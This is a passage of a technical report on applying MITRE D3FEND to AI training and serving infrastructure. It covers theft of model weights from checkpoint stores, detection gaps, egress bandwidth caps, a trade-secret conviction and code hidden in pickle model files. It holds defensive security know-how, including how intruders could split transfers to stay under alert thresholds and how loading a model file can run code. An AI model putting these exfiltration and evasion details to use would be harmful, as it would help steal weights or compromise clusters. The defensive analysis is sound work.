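# Applying MITRE D3FEND to machine-learning training and serving infrastructure

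## How D3FEND connects defenses to attacks

D3FEND is MITRE's public catalogue of methods for defending computer systems. MITRE is a non-profit American research organisation that works mostly for government. Each entry covers one method, such as encrypting a file or revoking a password, and the parts of a computer system it acts on. MITRE keeps the entries in a knowledge graph, a network of defined concepts and relations that software can query. The graph also contains descriptions of attacks in terms of the same parts, so a query can start from an attack and return defenses that might work against it.

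MITRE wrote the D3FEND catalogue for cybersecurity in general. An organisation that trains and serves AI models runs a lot of ordinary IT (files, accounts, servers, network links) and also has some less common assets, such as files of model weights. How useful D3FEND is to such an organisation depends on how it links defenses to attacks.

### Origin, funding and tactics

In 2021 Kaloroumakis and Smith described an early version of D3FEND, built by their team at MITRE, in *Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures*. MITRE's sponsors kept needing a way to specify what a defensive product does. Buyers needed to know which threats a vendor claimed its product addressed, but also how the product addressed them, in engineering terms, and under what conditions it would work.

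The D3FEND team reviewed over 500 patents from 2001 to 2018, because patents explain mechanisms in more detail than marketing papers do. Automatic topic modelling and summarisation gave results too poor to use. Starting from high-level categories also failed, because the team could not agree on terms without specific technologies to base them on. So analysts read the patents by hand and built the vocabulary from the bottom up. In doing so, they noticed that the kind of data a technology takes in explains much of how it works, and D3FEND's whole method of linking defenses to attacks grew out of that observation.

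Patents are in some ways an odd basis for D3FEND, because 40 percent of patented US inventions go unused, according to a figure Kaloroumakis and Smith cite. They catalogued methods whether or not anyone used them, so an entry in D3FEND is not evidence that a method works well in practice. Their sample also ends in 2018, before the large language models now in service, so there is little reason to expect D3FEND's original vocabulary to fit a training cluster.

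The Cybersecurity Directorate of the National Security Agency (NSA) funded the D3FEND research under a contract, according to MITRE's *About the D3FEND Knowledge Graph Project*. A beta came out in June 2021. When MITRE (2025) announced version 1.0, it listed the NSA, the Cyber Warfare Directorate in the Pentagon's acquisition office, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office as funders. The newest version of the ontology (D3FEND's formal vocabulary of classes and relations) in MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* is 1.6.0, dated 31 August 2026. Releases since late 2025 have imported techniques for attacking AI systems and extended the vocabulary to industrial and space systems.

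D3FEND groups its defensive techniques under seven tactics, the broad actions a defender can take. The 2021 paper had five. MITRE added a large set of techniques under the Model tactic in October 2022 and added the Restore tactic in October 2023. *MITRE D3FEND framework*, documentation from the software vendor ServiceNow, puts the total at over 200 techniques.

| Tactic | What the defender does | Example |
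|---|---|---|
| Model | Works out what systems exist and how they connect | Direct Physical Link Mapping |
| Harden | Makes a system more difficult to attack | File Encryption |
| Detect | Looks for signs of an attacker | File Integrity Monitoring |
| Isolate | Puts barriers between parts of a system | Executable Allowlisting |
| Deceive | Plants false targets | Decoy File |
| Evict | Removes the attacker or what the attacker left | File Eviction |
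| Restore | Returns a system to a known good state | Restore File |

The attacks in D3FEND come from two other MITRE catalogues, ATT&CK and ATLAS. D3FEND's term for an entry from either is "offensive technique". ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional IT systems and groups techniques by the attacker's aim, such as stealing credentials or keeping access to a system. Each technique has a number, such as T1530 for the theft of data from cloud storage. A suffix, as in T1098.001, marks a more specific variant of a broader technique. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, with numbers such as AML.T0024 for extracting information through the interface that a model's users query. Version 1.5.0 of the D3FEND ontology, of July 2026, incorporated ATT&CK v19.0 and ATLAS v2026.06.

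### The inference, step by step

D3FEND connects defenses to attacks through digital artifacts. A digital artifact is any digital object that an attacker or a defender acts on, such as a file, a password, a running process or a stream of network traffic. Kaloroumakis and Smith limit the catalogue to defenses that act on these artifacts. A strong password policy is therefore in scope because it changes how an organisation configures its systems, while security-awareness training is excluded because it doesn't act on any artifact.

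The link then takes three steps.

1. Someone records what an attack does to an artifact, using a verb. Web Shell, an attack in which an intruder plants a script on a web server in order to control it, *adds* a Web Script File.
2. Separately, someone records what a defense does to an artifact. File Integrity Monitoring *analyzes* a File.
3. A query looks for pairs in which the two artifacts match or one is a kind of the other. A Web Script File is a kind of File, so the query links File Integrity Monitoring to Web Shell.

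D3FEND describes each attack and each defense once, so nobody has to decide whether, for example, file integrity monitoring is a good answer to web shells. If there were 600 attacks and 200 defenses, this would take 800 descriptions, while judging every pair by hand would take 120,000 decisions. Avoiding those decisions is the scheme's attraction, but it also causes most of its problems. The approach saves work provided the descriptions are accurate, a condition that Kaloroumakis and Smith state.

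They give the rule in prose. In symbols, let $o$ be an offensive technique, $d$ a defensive technique, and $a$ and $b$ classes of artifact. Write $a \sqsubseteq b$ when $a$ is the same class as $b$ or a subclass of it, that is, a more specific class that inherits what is true of its parent. Then:

$$\text{associated-with}(o,a)\;\wedge\;\text{associated-with}(d,b)\;\wedge\;a \sqsubseteq b\;\Rightarrow\;\text{may-counter}(d,o)$$

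*Associated-with* covers a range of more specific verbs, and the paper lists produces, executes, analyzes, accesses and installs among them. The rule requires only the general relation, so an attack that steals an object and an attack that creates one get the same defenses, as long as the objects belong to the same class.

The condition $a \sqsubseteq b$ accounts for subclasses. The paper's example starts with the configuration file of a Linux background service and moves up through three broader classes (service configuration files, system configuration files, and configuration files in general) to File. A defense recorded once against File is linked to attacks on every subclass of File. A user can also start from File and look up the defenses recorded against any narrower kind of file. These links deserve more suspicion, because an attack on files in general may not involve the kind that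 the defense protects.

D3FEND's query output follows the structure of the rule. For the attack Credentials from Password Stores, the columns list the attack, its verb and its artifact, then the defense's artifact, verb and name. This attack *accesses* a password store, a database file, an in-memory password store and the macOS keychain, and D3FEND links each one to defenses separately. According to *D3FEND Ontology Resources*, MITRE publishes the derived links as data files separate from the ontology, and anyone who loads the ontology into a graph database can regenerate them with queries.

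The links also change when someone edits an artifact. In June 2022, MITRE specified more precisely what attackers touch when they guess passwords by brute force. This gave the defense Strong Password Policy new matches, even though the defense itself had not improved.

### Why the result is only a "may"

The rule's conclusion is deliberately weak. A technique under Detect gets the relation *may-detect*, one under Isolate gets *may-isolate*, and so on. Ontology 1.3.0 (December 2025) defines five such relations, one for each tactic in the 2021 paper. It also defines *detects* as a separate, stronger relation.

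The ontology's logic explains the caution. dogesec, a company that makes threat-intelligence software, explains in an undated blog post that many of the important relationships are expressed as "some values from" restrictions. Such a restriction states only that a technique acts on at least one member of a class. Web Shell adds some web script file, and File Encryption encrypts some file. Both statements hold even if the encrypted file is a payroll spreadsheet on another machine, so they don't imply that the encryption hinders the web shell. The link between the two techniques comes from the query rather than the logic, so "may" is the accurate word for the result.

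MITRE labels the attack mappings in its technique entries "inferred, experimental", as in the undated entry *Reissue Credential*. Industrial Cyber's *MITRE releases D3FEND framework as a complement to its existing ATT&CK structure* quotes MITRE at the 2021 launch calling the mappings "fundamental generalizations" and arguing that expert knowledge in security is often just knowledge of how computers work, carefully applied. This defense is partly right. An expert who hears that an attacker has planted a file will think of scanning files, deleting them and restricting who can write them, and the rule produces all three. But the expert will then discard suggestions that make no sense for this attack, and the rule has no step for that.

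D3FEND's team has also drawn some links by hand. ATT&CK has its own list of mitigations, and the team matched these to D3FEND techniques, with comments, in MITRE's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings*. For instance, the team matched Active Directory Configuration to Domain Trust Policy, Authentication Cache Invalidation and User Account Permissions, and noted that the mitigation is very broad. The comments show that a person looked at each pair, but some are old. One refers to source-code hardening techniques as future additions, although version 1.0.0 added them in December 2024.

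### A full example: added cloud credentials

ATT&CK's T1098.001, Additional Cloud Credentials, is a common attack on companies that rent computing from a cloud provider. An attacker who has already broken into an account adds their own credential to it, such as a second access key. MITRE's *Additional Cloud Credentials*, an undated D3FEND entry, gives the purpose as keeping persistent access to the victim's accounts and machines.

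dogesec prints the ontology's record for the attack. It has two ties to artifacts: the attack *creates* a Credential, and it *produces* Intranet Administrative Network Traffic. dogesec follows the first and arrives at nine defenses. (The second would lead to defenses that act on network traffic.) The company does not grade the nine. The last column below does, by asking what each would do about a key that the attacker has already added.

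| Defense | What it does | Effect on the added key |
|---|---|---|
| Credential Revocation | Deletes credentials permanently | Removes it, once someone has found it |
| Credential Compromise Scope Analysis | Works out which credentials an intruder may hold | Can help with the search |
| Authentication Cache Invalidation | Clears stored logins and tokens | Can end open sessions; the key can start new ones |
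| Credential Rotation | Replaces credentials regularly | Works only if rotation also removes keys that nobody has listed |
| Reissue Credential | Gives a user a new credential in place of the old one | None; the extra key stays |
| Multi-factor Authentication | Demands a second proof of identity | Can prevent the original break-in; may not apply to keys |
| Credential Transmission Scoping | Limits which services receive a credential | Little |
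| Decoy User Credential | Plants a fake credential to catch thieves | Little; this attacker makes a real one |
| Credential Hardening | Parent of several techniques, such as certificate pinning | Depends on which technique |

Of the nine defenses, one removes the key and perhaps three more help. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2020, revised October 2024), the ATT&CK entry for this technique, supports the low ratings for two others. It warns that application passwords may keep working after a user's main password has changed, which is the gap in Reissue Credential. It also describes a campaign in which the criminal group Scattered Spider created temporary credentials in Amazon's cloud that let it move from the command line to console sessions without multi-factor authentication, which D3FEND's query returns as a defense against this technique.

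The chain is still valid, and D3FEND's entries for some of the nine agree with dogesec's path. Both Reissue Credential and MITRE's *Credential Revocation*, also undated, list Account Manipulation, the parent technique of T1098.001, among the related attacks. The rule's weakness is that it does not distinguish between stealing a credential and creating one. Most of the nine make good sense against theft, but T1098.001 creates a credential. Credential is also a broad class. The definition in MITRE's *D3FEND Credential Taxonomy* puts cloud access keys in the same class as PINs, access badges, fingerprints and behavioural patterns, and gives an access card or key fob as the typical case.

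A security engineer could still find the list useful. Its nine candidates take a minute to read and include the right answer, and someone who had thought only of resetting the password would learn that revocation is a separate step.

### Two ways the chain fails

D3FEND sometimes links an attack to no defenses because nobody has recorded an artifact for that attack. An undated D3FEND entry, MITRE's *Cloud Instance Metadata API*, covers T1522, an attack in which an intruder on a rented server requests the server's credentials from the cloud provider's internal information service. In place of the graph of defenses, the entry shows the notice "There are no artifacts defined on this offensive technique (yet)." ATT&CK has since replaced the number T1522 with a newer one, so the entry is an example of the problem but does not prove that a gap still exists. An empty result does not mean that there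 are no defenses. This attack has several obvious ones, such as blocking ordinary programs from reaching the information service.

The opposite failure is harder to spot because the query returns many defenses. When the attack's artifact inherits from a very general class, the query returns every defense recorded against that class. For example, in undated query output from MITRE, the artifact for Web Shell is Web Script File, which is a subclass of Executable Script, then Executable File, then File. The query returns fifteen defenses, all inherited: four from Executable File and eleven from File.

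Some of the fifteen defenses are useful. File Integrity Monitoring would detect a new script in a web server's folder, and Executable Allowlisting might stop it from running. File Encryption is nearly useless here, because it keeps outsiders from reading a file, but this attacker wrote the file and wants the server to run it. D3FEND suggests encryption because a web script is a file and encryption applies to files. For the same reason, it links those eleven defenses to every attack on any kind of file, so they are a poor guide to what is particular about one attack. D3FEND also doesn't rank its results, so it lists useful and useless suggestions together.

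A narrow artifact avoids this problem. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response in Security Orchestration Automation* (Huang, Robin and colleagues, 2025) works through an attack called Dynamic Resolution, in which malicious software on a compromised server keeps looking up new addresses for the machine that controls it. The artifact is Outbound Internet DNS Lookup Traffic, meaning requests from inside the network to translate a domain name into an address. D3FEND links this artifact to DNS Denylisting, which blocks lookups of known malicious domains. Because the attacker depends on these lookups, a defense that interferes with them also interferes with the attack. The same rule paired encryption with web shells, but it works here because the traffic is described in enough detail.

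### A minimal AI cluster

Four parts are enough to put these links to work on AI systems.

- The **checkpoint store** is shared storage for checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.
- **GPU nodes** are servers that hold the accelerator chips on which models train and run.
- The **scheduler** decides which job runs on which nodes. Slurm is common in research computing. Kubernetes, which Huang and colleagues use as their own test case, manages containers, the sealed packages in which much modern software runs.
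- The **inference endpoint** is the network interface through which users and programs send inputs to the model and receive its outputs.

To train a model with 70 billion weights, for example, an engineer submits a job to the scheduler, specifying the software to run, the number of nodes and where in the checkpoint store to save the results. The scheduler picks free nodes and starts a process on each. These processes need their own credentials to read the training data and write to the store. During training, the weights are in the accelerators' memory, and the nodes exchange updates over a fast internal network.

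The processes periodically write a checkpoint to the store. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. To resume training after a crash, the checkpoint must also hold the optimizer state, which consists of the running averages and high-precision weight copies that the training algorithm uses to compute its next step. This commonly adds twelve bytes per weight, bringing the checkpoint to 980 gigabytes. When a node fails, the scheduler restarts the job on other nodes, which read the latest checkpoint from the store. A long run therefore both writes to the store and reads from it without human involvement.

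At the end of training, the engineer chooses one checkpoint, drops the optimizer state and saves a 140-gigabyte model file for serving. The scheduler starts a serving process on another set of GPU nodes, which loads the file into accelerator memory, splitting it across several chips if it doesn't fit on one. The inference endpoint checks each caller's key, passes the input to the serving process and sends back the output. Users never touch the model file, but copies of the weights exist in the old checkpoints, the serving file and the memory of the serving nodes, and different people and programs can reach each copy.

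D3FEND's vocabulary already covers much of this infrastructure. A checkpoint saved to disk is a file, a training job is a set of processes, and the key that lets a job write to the checkpoint store is a credential. An intruder who adds a second key to the account that runs the training jobs, and so gains access to the checkpoint store, is using ATT&CK technique T1098.001. D3FEND's query returns the same nine defenses for this technique whether the target is a training system or an online shop.

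## Checkpoint stores and the theft of model weights

If the intruder's second key works and its training account can read the checkpoint store, the intruder still has to find the right checkpoint, read it and get it out of the company. ATT&CK has a technique for each step, but D3FEND returns no defenses for reading the checkpoint.

Developers that rent computing often keep checkpoints in object storage, a cloud service that holds files, called objects, in named containers called buckets. Programs ask the provider to list, read or write objects, and the provider checks whether the identity behind each request has permission. An intruder with a stolen identity can therefore list, read or write any objects that identity has permission to.

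1. List the buckets' contents (T1619, Cloud Storage Object Discovery). On Amazon's cloud the request is called ListObjectsV2, according to the ATT&CK entry, MITRE's *Cloud Storage Object Discovery*. Names and sizes usually give away which checkpoint is the newest.
2. Read the checkpoint (T1530, Data from Cloud Storage). Amazon's request is GetObject, and MITRE's *Cloud Storage Access* (2021) lists equivalents for Microsoft's and Google's clouds.
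3. Send the copy to a storage account that the intruder controls (T1567.002, Exfiltration to Cloud Storage).

Copying checkpoints from cloud storage takes little skill. MITRE's *Data from Cloud Storage* (2019), the ATT&CK entry for T1530, names a tool called Pacu that can list and download files in Amazon S3 buckets.

The third step isn't always needed. If the intruder uses the stolen key from a laptop at home, GetObject downloads the weights directly to it, and T1530 covers the whole removal. The intruder can also have the provider copy the checkpoint into a bucket under another account, which ATT&CK treats as a different technique, Transfer Data to Cloud Account. T1567.002 fits an intruder who works from a machine inside the company. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) lists operating systems and virtualisation hosts, rather than cloud infrastructure, as the platforms for T1567.002.

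### What D3FEND returns for a bucket

As of 2 December 2026, MITRE's D3FEND entry for T1530, *Data from Cloud Storage*, lists no artifacts for the technique, so the query returns no defenses.

The T1522 entry in the previous section carried the same notice, but ATT&CK had retired that number. T1530 is current, and MITRE revised its ATT&CK entry in May 2026. MITRE's *D3FEND*, a listing of ontology version 0.12.0-BETA-1 from March 2023, also has no artifact for T1530, so the gap is at least that old.

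The steps before and after T1530 do have artifacts. In early December 2026, MITRE's *Cloud Storage Object Discovery*, the D3FEND entry for T1619, showed a relationship graph in the place where the T1530 entry has the notice. MITRE's *Exfiltration to Cloud Storage* also showed one in late November. The specific links in the table below come from the 2023 listing, and MITRE may have changed them since. The table also includes the use of the stolen identity (T1078.004 in ATT&CK).

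| Step | Technique | Artifact in D3FEND |
|---|---|---|
| Use the stolen identity | T1078.004 | Cloud User Account (2023) |
| List the buckets' contents | T1619 | Cloud Storage (2023) |
| Read the checkpoint | T1530 | None (2023 and December 2026) |
| Send it out | T1567.002 | Outbound Internet Encrypted Web Traffic (2023) |

Some of the resulting advice is good. In MITRE's 2023 listing, a Cloud User Account is a kind of User Account, and the defense Account Locking disables a User Account. The rule therefore suggests locking the stolen account, which is the right response once someone has noticed the theft.

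The advice for sending is weaker. Because the artifact is a kind of network traffic, the rule adds general traffic defenses such as Client-server Payload Profiling, which compares the contents of connections with a normal pattern. An AI cluster sends encrypted traffic to its cloud provider's storage all day, and MITRE warns that exfiltration to a storage service is well hidden when machines on the network already use that service. The domain name can also be the same if the intruder's bucket is with the same provider.

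SPARTA's *Outbound Internet Encrypted Web Traffic* artifact is also limited to traffic on a connection that a host inside the network opens to a host outside. The intruder with the laptop opens the connection from outside, so the artifact doesn't describe the download.

D3FEND could describe the target of T1530 with an existing class. MITRE's *Cloud Storage*, as it stood on 8 September 2026, defines that class as "storage held within a computing cloud" and points to the matching "databucket" object in OCSF, a shared format for security logs. It also states that the class "has no direct neighbors in this release".

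It is easy to read too much into that statement. MITRE's *Network File Share Resource*, an undated entry for another class, has the same line, although the 2023 ontology links an attack to that class. D3FEND uses different wording when a class has no related techniques. MITRE's *File Encryption Event*, also undated, includes "No related defensive techniques in this release" under the relevant heading, but the Cloud Storage entry does not. Defenses may well be linked to Cloud Storage, but D3FEND doesn't connect any such defenses to T1530 because nobody has recorded that T1530 accesses Cloud Storage.

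The catalogue already contains at least one suitable defense. MITRE's undated entry *Remote File Access Mediation* covers controlling who can use files across a network and gives cloud storage as an example, so it applies to checkpoints in a bucket. But the query for T1530 doesn't return it. This gap isn't specific to machine learning, because a hospital that keeps scans in a bucket would get the same empty result.

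### The same checkpoint on a shared file system

Many clusters keep checkpoints on a shared file system, which appears on every node as an ordinary folder. Suppose an intruder has taken over an account on one node, and the folder holds the same checkpoint as the bucket did.

For checkpoints on a shared file system, ATT&CK uses different techniques. Looking for shared folders is T1135, and taking files from them is T1039. MITRE's *Network Share Discovery*, the undated D3FEND entry for T1135, has the "no artifacts defined" notice. MITRE's *Data from Network Shared Drive*, the entry for T1039, had a relationship graph on 4 December 2026, and the 2023 link is to Network File Share Resource. D3FEND therefore has an artifact for reading a checkpoint on a shared file system but none for finding it, which is the reverse of its coverage for buckets.

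T1005, Data from Local System, is a third relevant technique because programs on the node open the checkpoint by an ordinary file path. In MITRE's 2023 listing, T1005 accesses a File, so all the defenses recorded against File apply to it. SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defenses against them, lists ten D3FEND techniques for File, without giving the D3FEND version. The right-hand column shows how well each would work against an intruder who wants to read a genuine checkpoint.

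| D3FEND technique | Effect on the theft |
|---|---|
| File Encryption | Strong if the intruder can't get the key |
| Local File Permissions | Strong against accounts with no need to read checkpoints |
| Decoy File | Useful as an alarm, since no real job opens a fake checkpoint |
| Decoy Object | Parent of Decoy File |
| File Analysis, File Content Rules, File Hashing | Little; they mostly look for bad files, and this one is genuine |
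| File Eviction, File Removal | Little; they remove an attacker's files |
| Platform Hardening | Indirect; makes the node more difficult to take over |

Three of the ten are worth an engineer's time, which is better than nothing, but each has a condition attached.

**Encryption** protects a checkpoint only from those who cannot use the key. MITRE's *File Encryption* (undated) explains that large files normally get symmetric encryption, in which one key both encrypts and decrypts the file, while slower two-key methods protect that key. It advises constant monitoring for compromised private keys. Legitimate use is the harder problem on a training cluster, because a job that restarts at night has to decrypt its checkpoint with nobody present. The job's identity must therefore have access to the key, and an intruder who controls that identity gets the same access. Encryption still helps against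 others who handle the file, such as backup software, storage administrators and whoever disposes of old disks.

The protection that file permissions give depends on which computer enforces them. MITRE's undated entry *Local File Access Mediation* describes an operating system granting or denying each request for a local file. In some common set-ups of NFS, a file-sharing protocol, the file server relies on the node to identify the user making a request, so an intruder with administrator rights on the node can pose as any user. Remote File Access Mediation, the defense that was missing from the answer for buckets, is a better fit when the server does its own checks.

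**Decoy** checkpoints can sit beside the real ones and take up almost no disk space, because Linux can create a nearly empty file that reports a size of two terabytes. Administrators have to exclude the decoys from backups and virus scans, or the alarm will go off every night.

The rule may not link the File defenses to T1039 itself. MITRE defines a Network File Share Resource as a computer file that one host makes available to others, but the rule follows the class hierarchy, not the definitions, and SPARTA doesn't list Network File Share Resource as a kind of File. A user who looks up only T1039 could therefore miss File Encryption and Decoy File, even though both apply to the checkpoint.

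A storage snapshot is a copy of a whole storage volume at one moment, which administrators take for backup. An intruder who can create or copy one gets every checkpoint on the volume without opening any of them, and so bypasses decoys and file permissions. File Encryption still applies, because the files inside the snapshot remain encrypted. ATT&CK lists creating cloud snapshots as technique T1578.001, but MITRE's 2023 ontology recorded no artifact for it.

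The advice for protecting the same weights differs by storage location because ATT&CK divides data theft by where the data is stored, and D3FEND's contributors have recorded artifacts for only some of the resulting techniques. The rule does not depend on the file's contents or value. A developer that uses buckets should therefore look up T1005 and T1039 as well as T1530, then manually carry over the defenses that also work in a bucket, such as encrypting checkpoints before upload and planting decoy objects.

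### ATT&CK's own advice for reading a bucket

ATT&CK lists six mitigations for T1530, while D3FEND offers none. MITRE wrote these mitigations for cloud storage in general. The last column covers the case where the intruder has the identity of a training job, which must be able to read its own checkpoints.

| Mitigation | MITRE's advice | Against a stolen job identity |
|---|---|---|
| Filter Network Traffic | Accept requests only from expected IP addresses | Blocks the laptop; doesn't block a hijacked node |
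| User Account Management | Grant access only where needed; issue temporary tokens | Limits the loss to that job's checkpoints and the token's lifetime |
| Restrict File and Directory Permissions | Put access lists on storage systems and objects | Also limits which checkpoints the job can read |
| Encrypt Sensitive Information | Encrypt stored data; rotate keys after a breach | None if the store decrypts for every permitted reader |
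| Multi-factor Authentication | Require a second proof of identity | None; no person is present to give one |
| Audit | Check permissions often | Finds excessive access before a theft |

IP filtering is the most valuable of the six here, and MITRE recommends it specifically against stolen credentials. With a filter in place, a thief who has the key also needs a foothold inside the company. But an intruder may be able to remove the filter. MITRE reports that a group it calls Storm-0501 changed settings to expose Azure storage accounts that had not been remotely accessible. The identity that reads checkpoints should therefore not have permission to change the bucket's settings.

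D3FEND users can reach some of this advice indirectly, by looking up T1530's mitigations in ATT&CK and then following MITRE's manually created mapping from those mitigations back to D3FEND. The mapping doesn't depend on artifacts.

ATT&CK also has a detection strategy for T1530, DET0484. MITRE's *Multi-Platform Cloud Storage Exfiltration Behavior Chain* (2025) divides it into three analytics, or patterns to search for in logs. Two cover office products, such as OneDrive and SharePoint. The third covers Amazon's storage and looks for a new user or role that suddenly reads many objects, followed by a large transfer to addresses outside the company. The defender supplies a list of expected addresses and sets the time window (MITRE's example is ten minutes).

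Parts of this pattern are unreliable on training clusters. A job that restarts after a crash reads an entire checkpoint at once, so a burst of reads is normal. The stolen identity may have been in use for months, in which case it won't count as new. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Cloud Storage Object Discovery* (2025) proposes unusual listing as the sign of T1619, but this is also unreliable if jobs list the bucket to find their latest checkpoint.

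The best remaining sign of theft is a large transfer to an unfamiliar address. The analytic looks for such transfers in Amazon's flow logs, which record traffic through the customer's private cloud network. If an intruder downloads the weights from the bucket to a laptop over the public internet, the traffic doesn't pass through that network, so the flow logs won't contain it. Amazon's audit log can record the reads and the address they came from, but only if the customer has turned on logging of individual object requests, which is off by default.

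### Limiting how much data can leave

Large models are slow to steal. A model with $N$ weights at $b$ bytes each, sent over a link of $r$ bits per second, takes

$$t = \frac{8bN}{r}$$

seconds to move. With a trillion weights at two bytes each, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second that takes 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours, so an intruder could finish in one night. At 10 megabits per second it takes 18.5 days.

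| Target | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million customer records of 1 kB | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Model with 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| Model with a trillion weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

The slower link protects weights because they are far larger than almost anything that has a legitimate reason to leave the same systems. It would do little to protect customer records and nothing to stop the theft of a password. A checkpoint store needs to send data to GPU nodes at very high speed, but it rarely needs to send anything to the internet. An incomplete copy of the weights also loses much of its value, because a model with half its layers missing doesn't work, whereas half a customer database is still worth selling. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits, which it calls egress bandwidth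 controls, for the systems that hold its model weights.

The place of the limit matters. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion weekly users, who each receive 1,000 words a week. At six bytes a word it sends out 6 terabytes of text weekly, three times the size of the trillion-weight model, so a cap on the company's total traffic would be useless. The store needs its own cap, close to zero, and each group of serving nodes needs one that fits the text it produces. (Text that leaves under such a cap can still help someone copy a model through its outputs, which is a different attack.)

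A cap on outbound data also has to cover every route by which data can leave. A cap on the company's internet link won't stop an intruder who can read the bucket directly from outside or have the provider copy it to another account, so the company has to close those routes first with permissions and IP filtering. Planned transfers, such as sending a finished model to a data center abroad, need an exception that more than one person approves.

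An intruder with access to computing power inside the network can compress the weights before copying them out. Storing each weight in four bits, with some loss of quality, reduces the trillion-weight model to 500 gigabytes, which takes 4.6 days to transfer at 10 megabits per second. That is still long enough for a security team to notice if someone watches the total data sent, but a cap without an alarm only delays the theft.

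Alerts on individual transfers are a poor substitute for a running total across all identities, which counts the same bytes however an intruder divides them. Suppose an alarm goes off when one identity downloads more than 100 megabytes in ten minutes, a threshold that combines two of the example settings in DET0484. An intruder who stays just below it needs 139 days to download 2 terabytes with one identity, but only seven days with twenty. ATT&CK lists sending data in small pieces as technique T1030. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* looks for repeated transfers of nearly equal size, with a tolerance of 5 percent as an example, so an intruder could avoid it by varying the sizes.

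D3FEND's closest match is *Per Host Download-Upload Ratio Analysis*, an undated MITRE entry. The technique compares how much data a machine receives with how much it sends, establishes a normal range over hours or days, and raises an alert when the ratio passes a threshold. MITRE notes that a system may limit its alerts to large transfers to external hosts. That limit is essential on a cluster, where nodes routinely write whole checkpoints to the store. The technique detects unusual transfers but doesn't stop them.

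D3FEND cannot account for the size of a bandwidth cap. An entry could state that a defense restricts outbound traffic, but caps of 10 megabits and 10 gigabits per second would then get the same links in the ontology, even though copying the weights out would take 18.5 days under the first and 27 minutes under the second. The obstacle is partly vocabulary, since the ontology's format can hold numbers and the 2023 version already allows them for things like version fields. But the inference rule only checks whether two classes of artifact match. To judge a cap, a developer has to divide the size of a particular file by the speed of a particular network link, outside D3FEND.

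### A theft of AI secrets that reached a verdict

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips, networking and software of Google's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said that over about a year from May 2022, he copied text from internal files into the notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

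The last step matches ATT&CK's description of T1567.002 almost exactly, including the cover that MITRE warns about, because a Google laptop on Google's network was sending files to Google's own storage service. The earlier steps differ from the bucket scenario because Ding was an employee with permission to read the source files and did not need a stolen identity. IP filtering and multi-factor authentication do not stop an authorized reader. Decoy files might have helped if Ding had opened one. Defenses that track the original file would not have followed its text into a new PDF.

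A cap on outbound volume would have failed too. Even at 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages come to only 200 megabytes, which take under three minutes to upload at 10 megabits per second. A trillion-weight model would have required uploading 10,000 times as much data. A cap is better suited to protecting weights, and the documents that explain how to build and train a model need other protection.

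## Model files that carry malicious code or tampered weights

Ding took material out of a company, but attackers can also put malicious or tampered models in. An intruder can do this with write access to the company's model store, and a stranger can do it if the company downloads models from the internet. Jobs usually fetch models by name from a model registry, a service that stores models and their versions. Some companies run their own registry, and many also use public hubs such as Hugging Face.

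A downloaded model file may contain a hidden program that runs while the job loads the file, or it may contain only weights, some of which an attacker has altered to change the model's behaviour. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), the full ATLAS catalogue, lists code in AI artifacts under the aim of Execution and manipulated models under Persistence, where the attacker wants to keep a foothold. D3FEND contains good defenses against the hidden program, although its query doesn't find them. It has much less to offer against altered weights.

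### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and for years it was the normal way to save a model. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Loading a model goes roughly like this:

1. The interpreter places simple values, such as numbers and pieces of text, on a stack.
2. An instruction names a function, and Python imports it.
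3. Another instruction calls the function with values from the stack. In an honest model file, the function rebuilds a tensor, which is a grid of weights.
4. The result goes back on the stack, and the interpreter carries on until it has rebuilt the whole model.

The format itself doesn't restrict step 2 to functions that rebuild tensors. A file can name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it with all the job's permissions before the program loading the model receives anything it could inspect. On a training cluster, the job also holds a credential for the checkpoint store, so the hidden code could start copying weights from inside the network.

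PyTorch, the library behind most large models, traditionally saves a model as a zip archive, with the weights in separate entries and a small pickle that describes how to assemble them. A dangerous 140-gigabyte file may therefore differ from a safe one by a few hundred bytes.

One remedy is to keep the format and restrict step 2 to a short list of approved functions. PyTorch made this "weights only" loading the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. This is an improvement, but in April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that a crafted file could still run code in the restricted mode of version 2.5.1 and earlier. Developers who had turned the mode on by hand in those versions had less protection than it seemed.

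### Formats that hold only weights

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a plain-text header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions, and start and end positions in the numerical data that makes up the rest of the file. A loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, so it does not need to import or call any function named in the file.

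The layout is also easy to check. If tensor $i$ has dimensions $n_{i,1}, n_{i,2}, \dots$ and uses $b_i$ bytes per number, its positions must satisfy

$$\text{end}_i - \text{start}_i = b_i \prod_j n_{i,j}$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 tensor at two bytes per weight must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes. The format also forbids gaps between tensors, so the data section has no unused space where a second file could be hidden.

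A model download can be unsafe even if its weights file is safe. Model repositories often include Python code for unusual architectures, and some loading tools will run it if the user agrees. Other formats that don't use pickle can also be unsafe. Keras, another machine-learning library, has a safe mode that rejects Python code embedded in a model, but according to an advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, loading an untrusted model could still overwrite files and in many cases lead to code execution.

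### Unsafe files on public hubs

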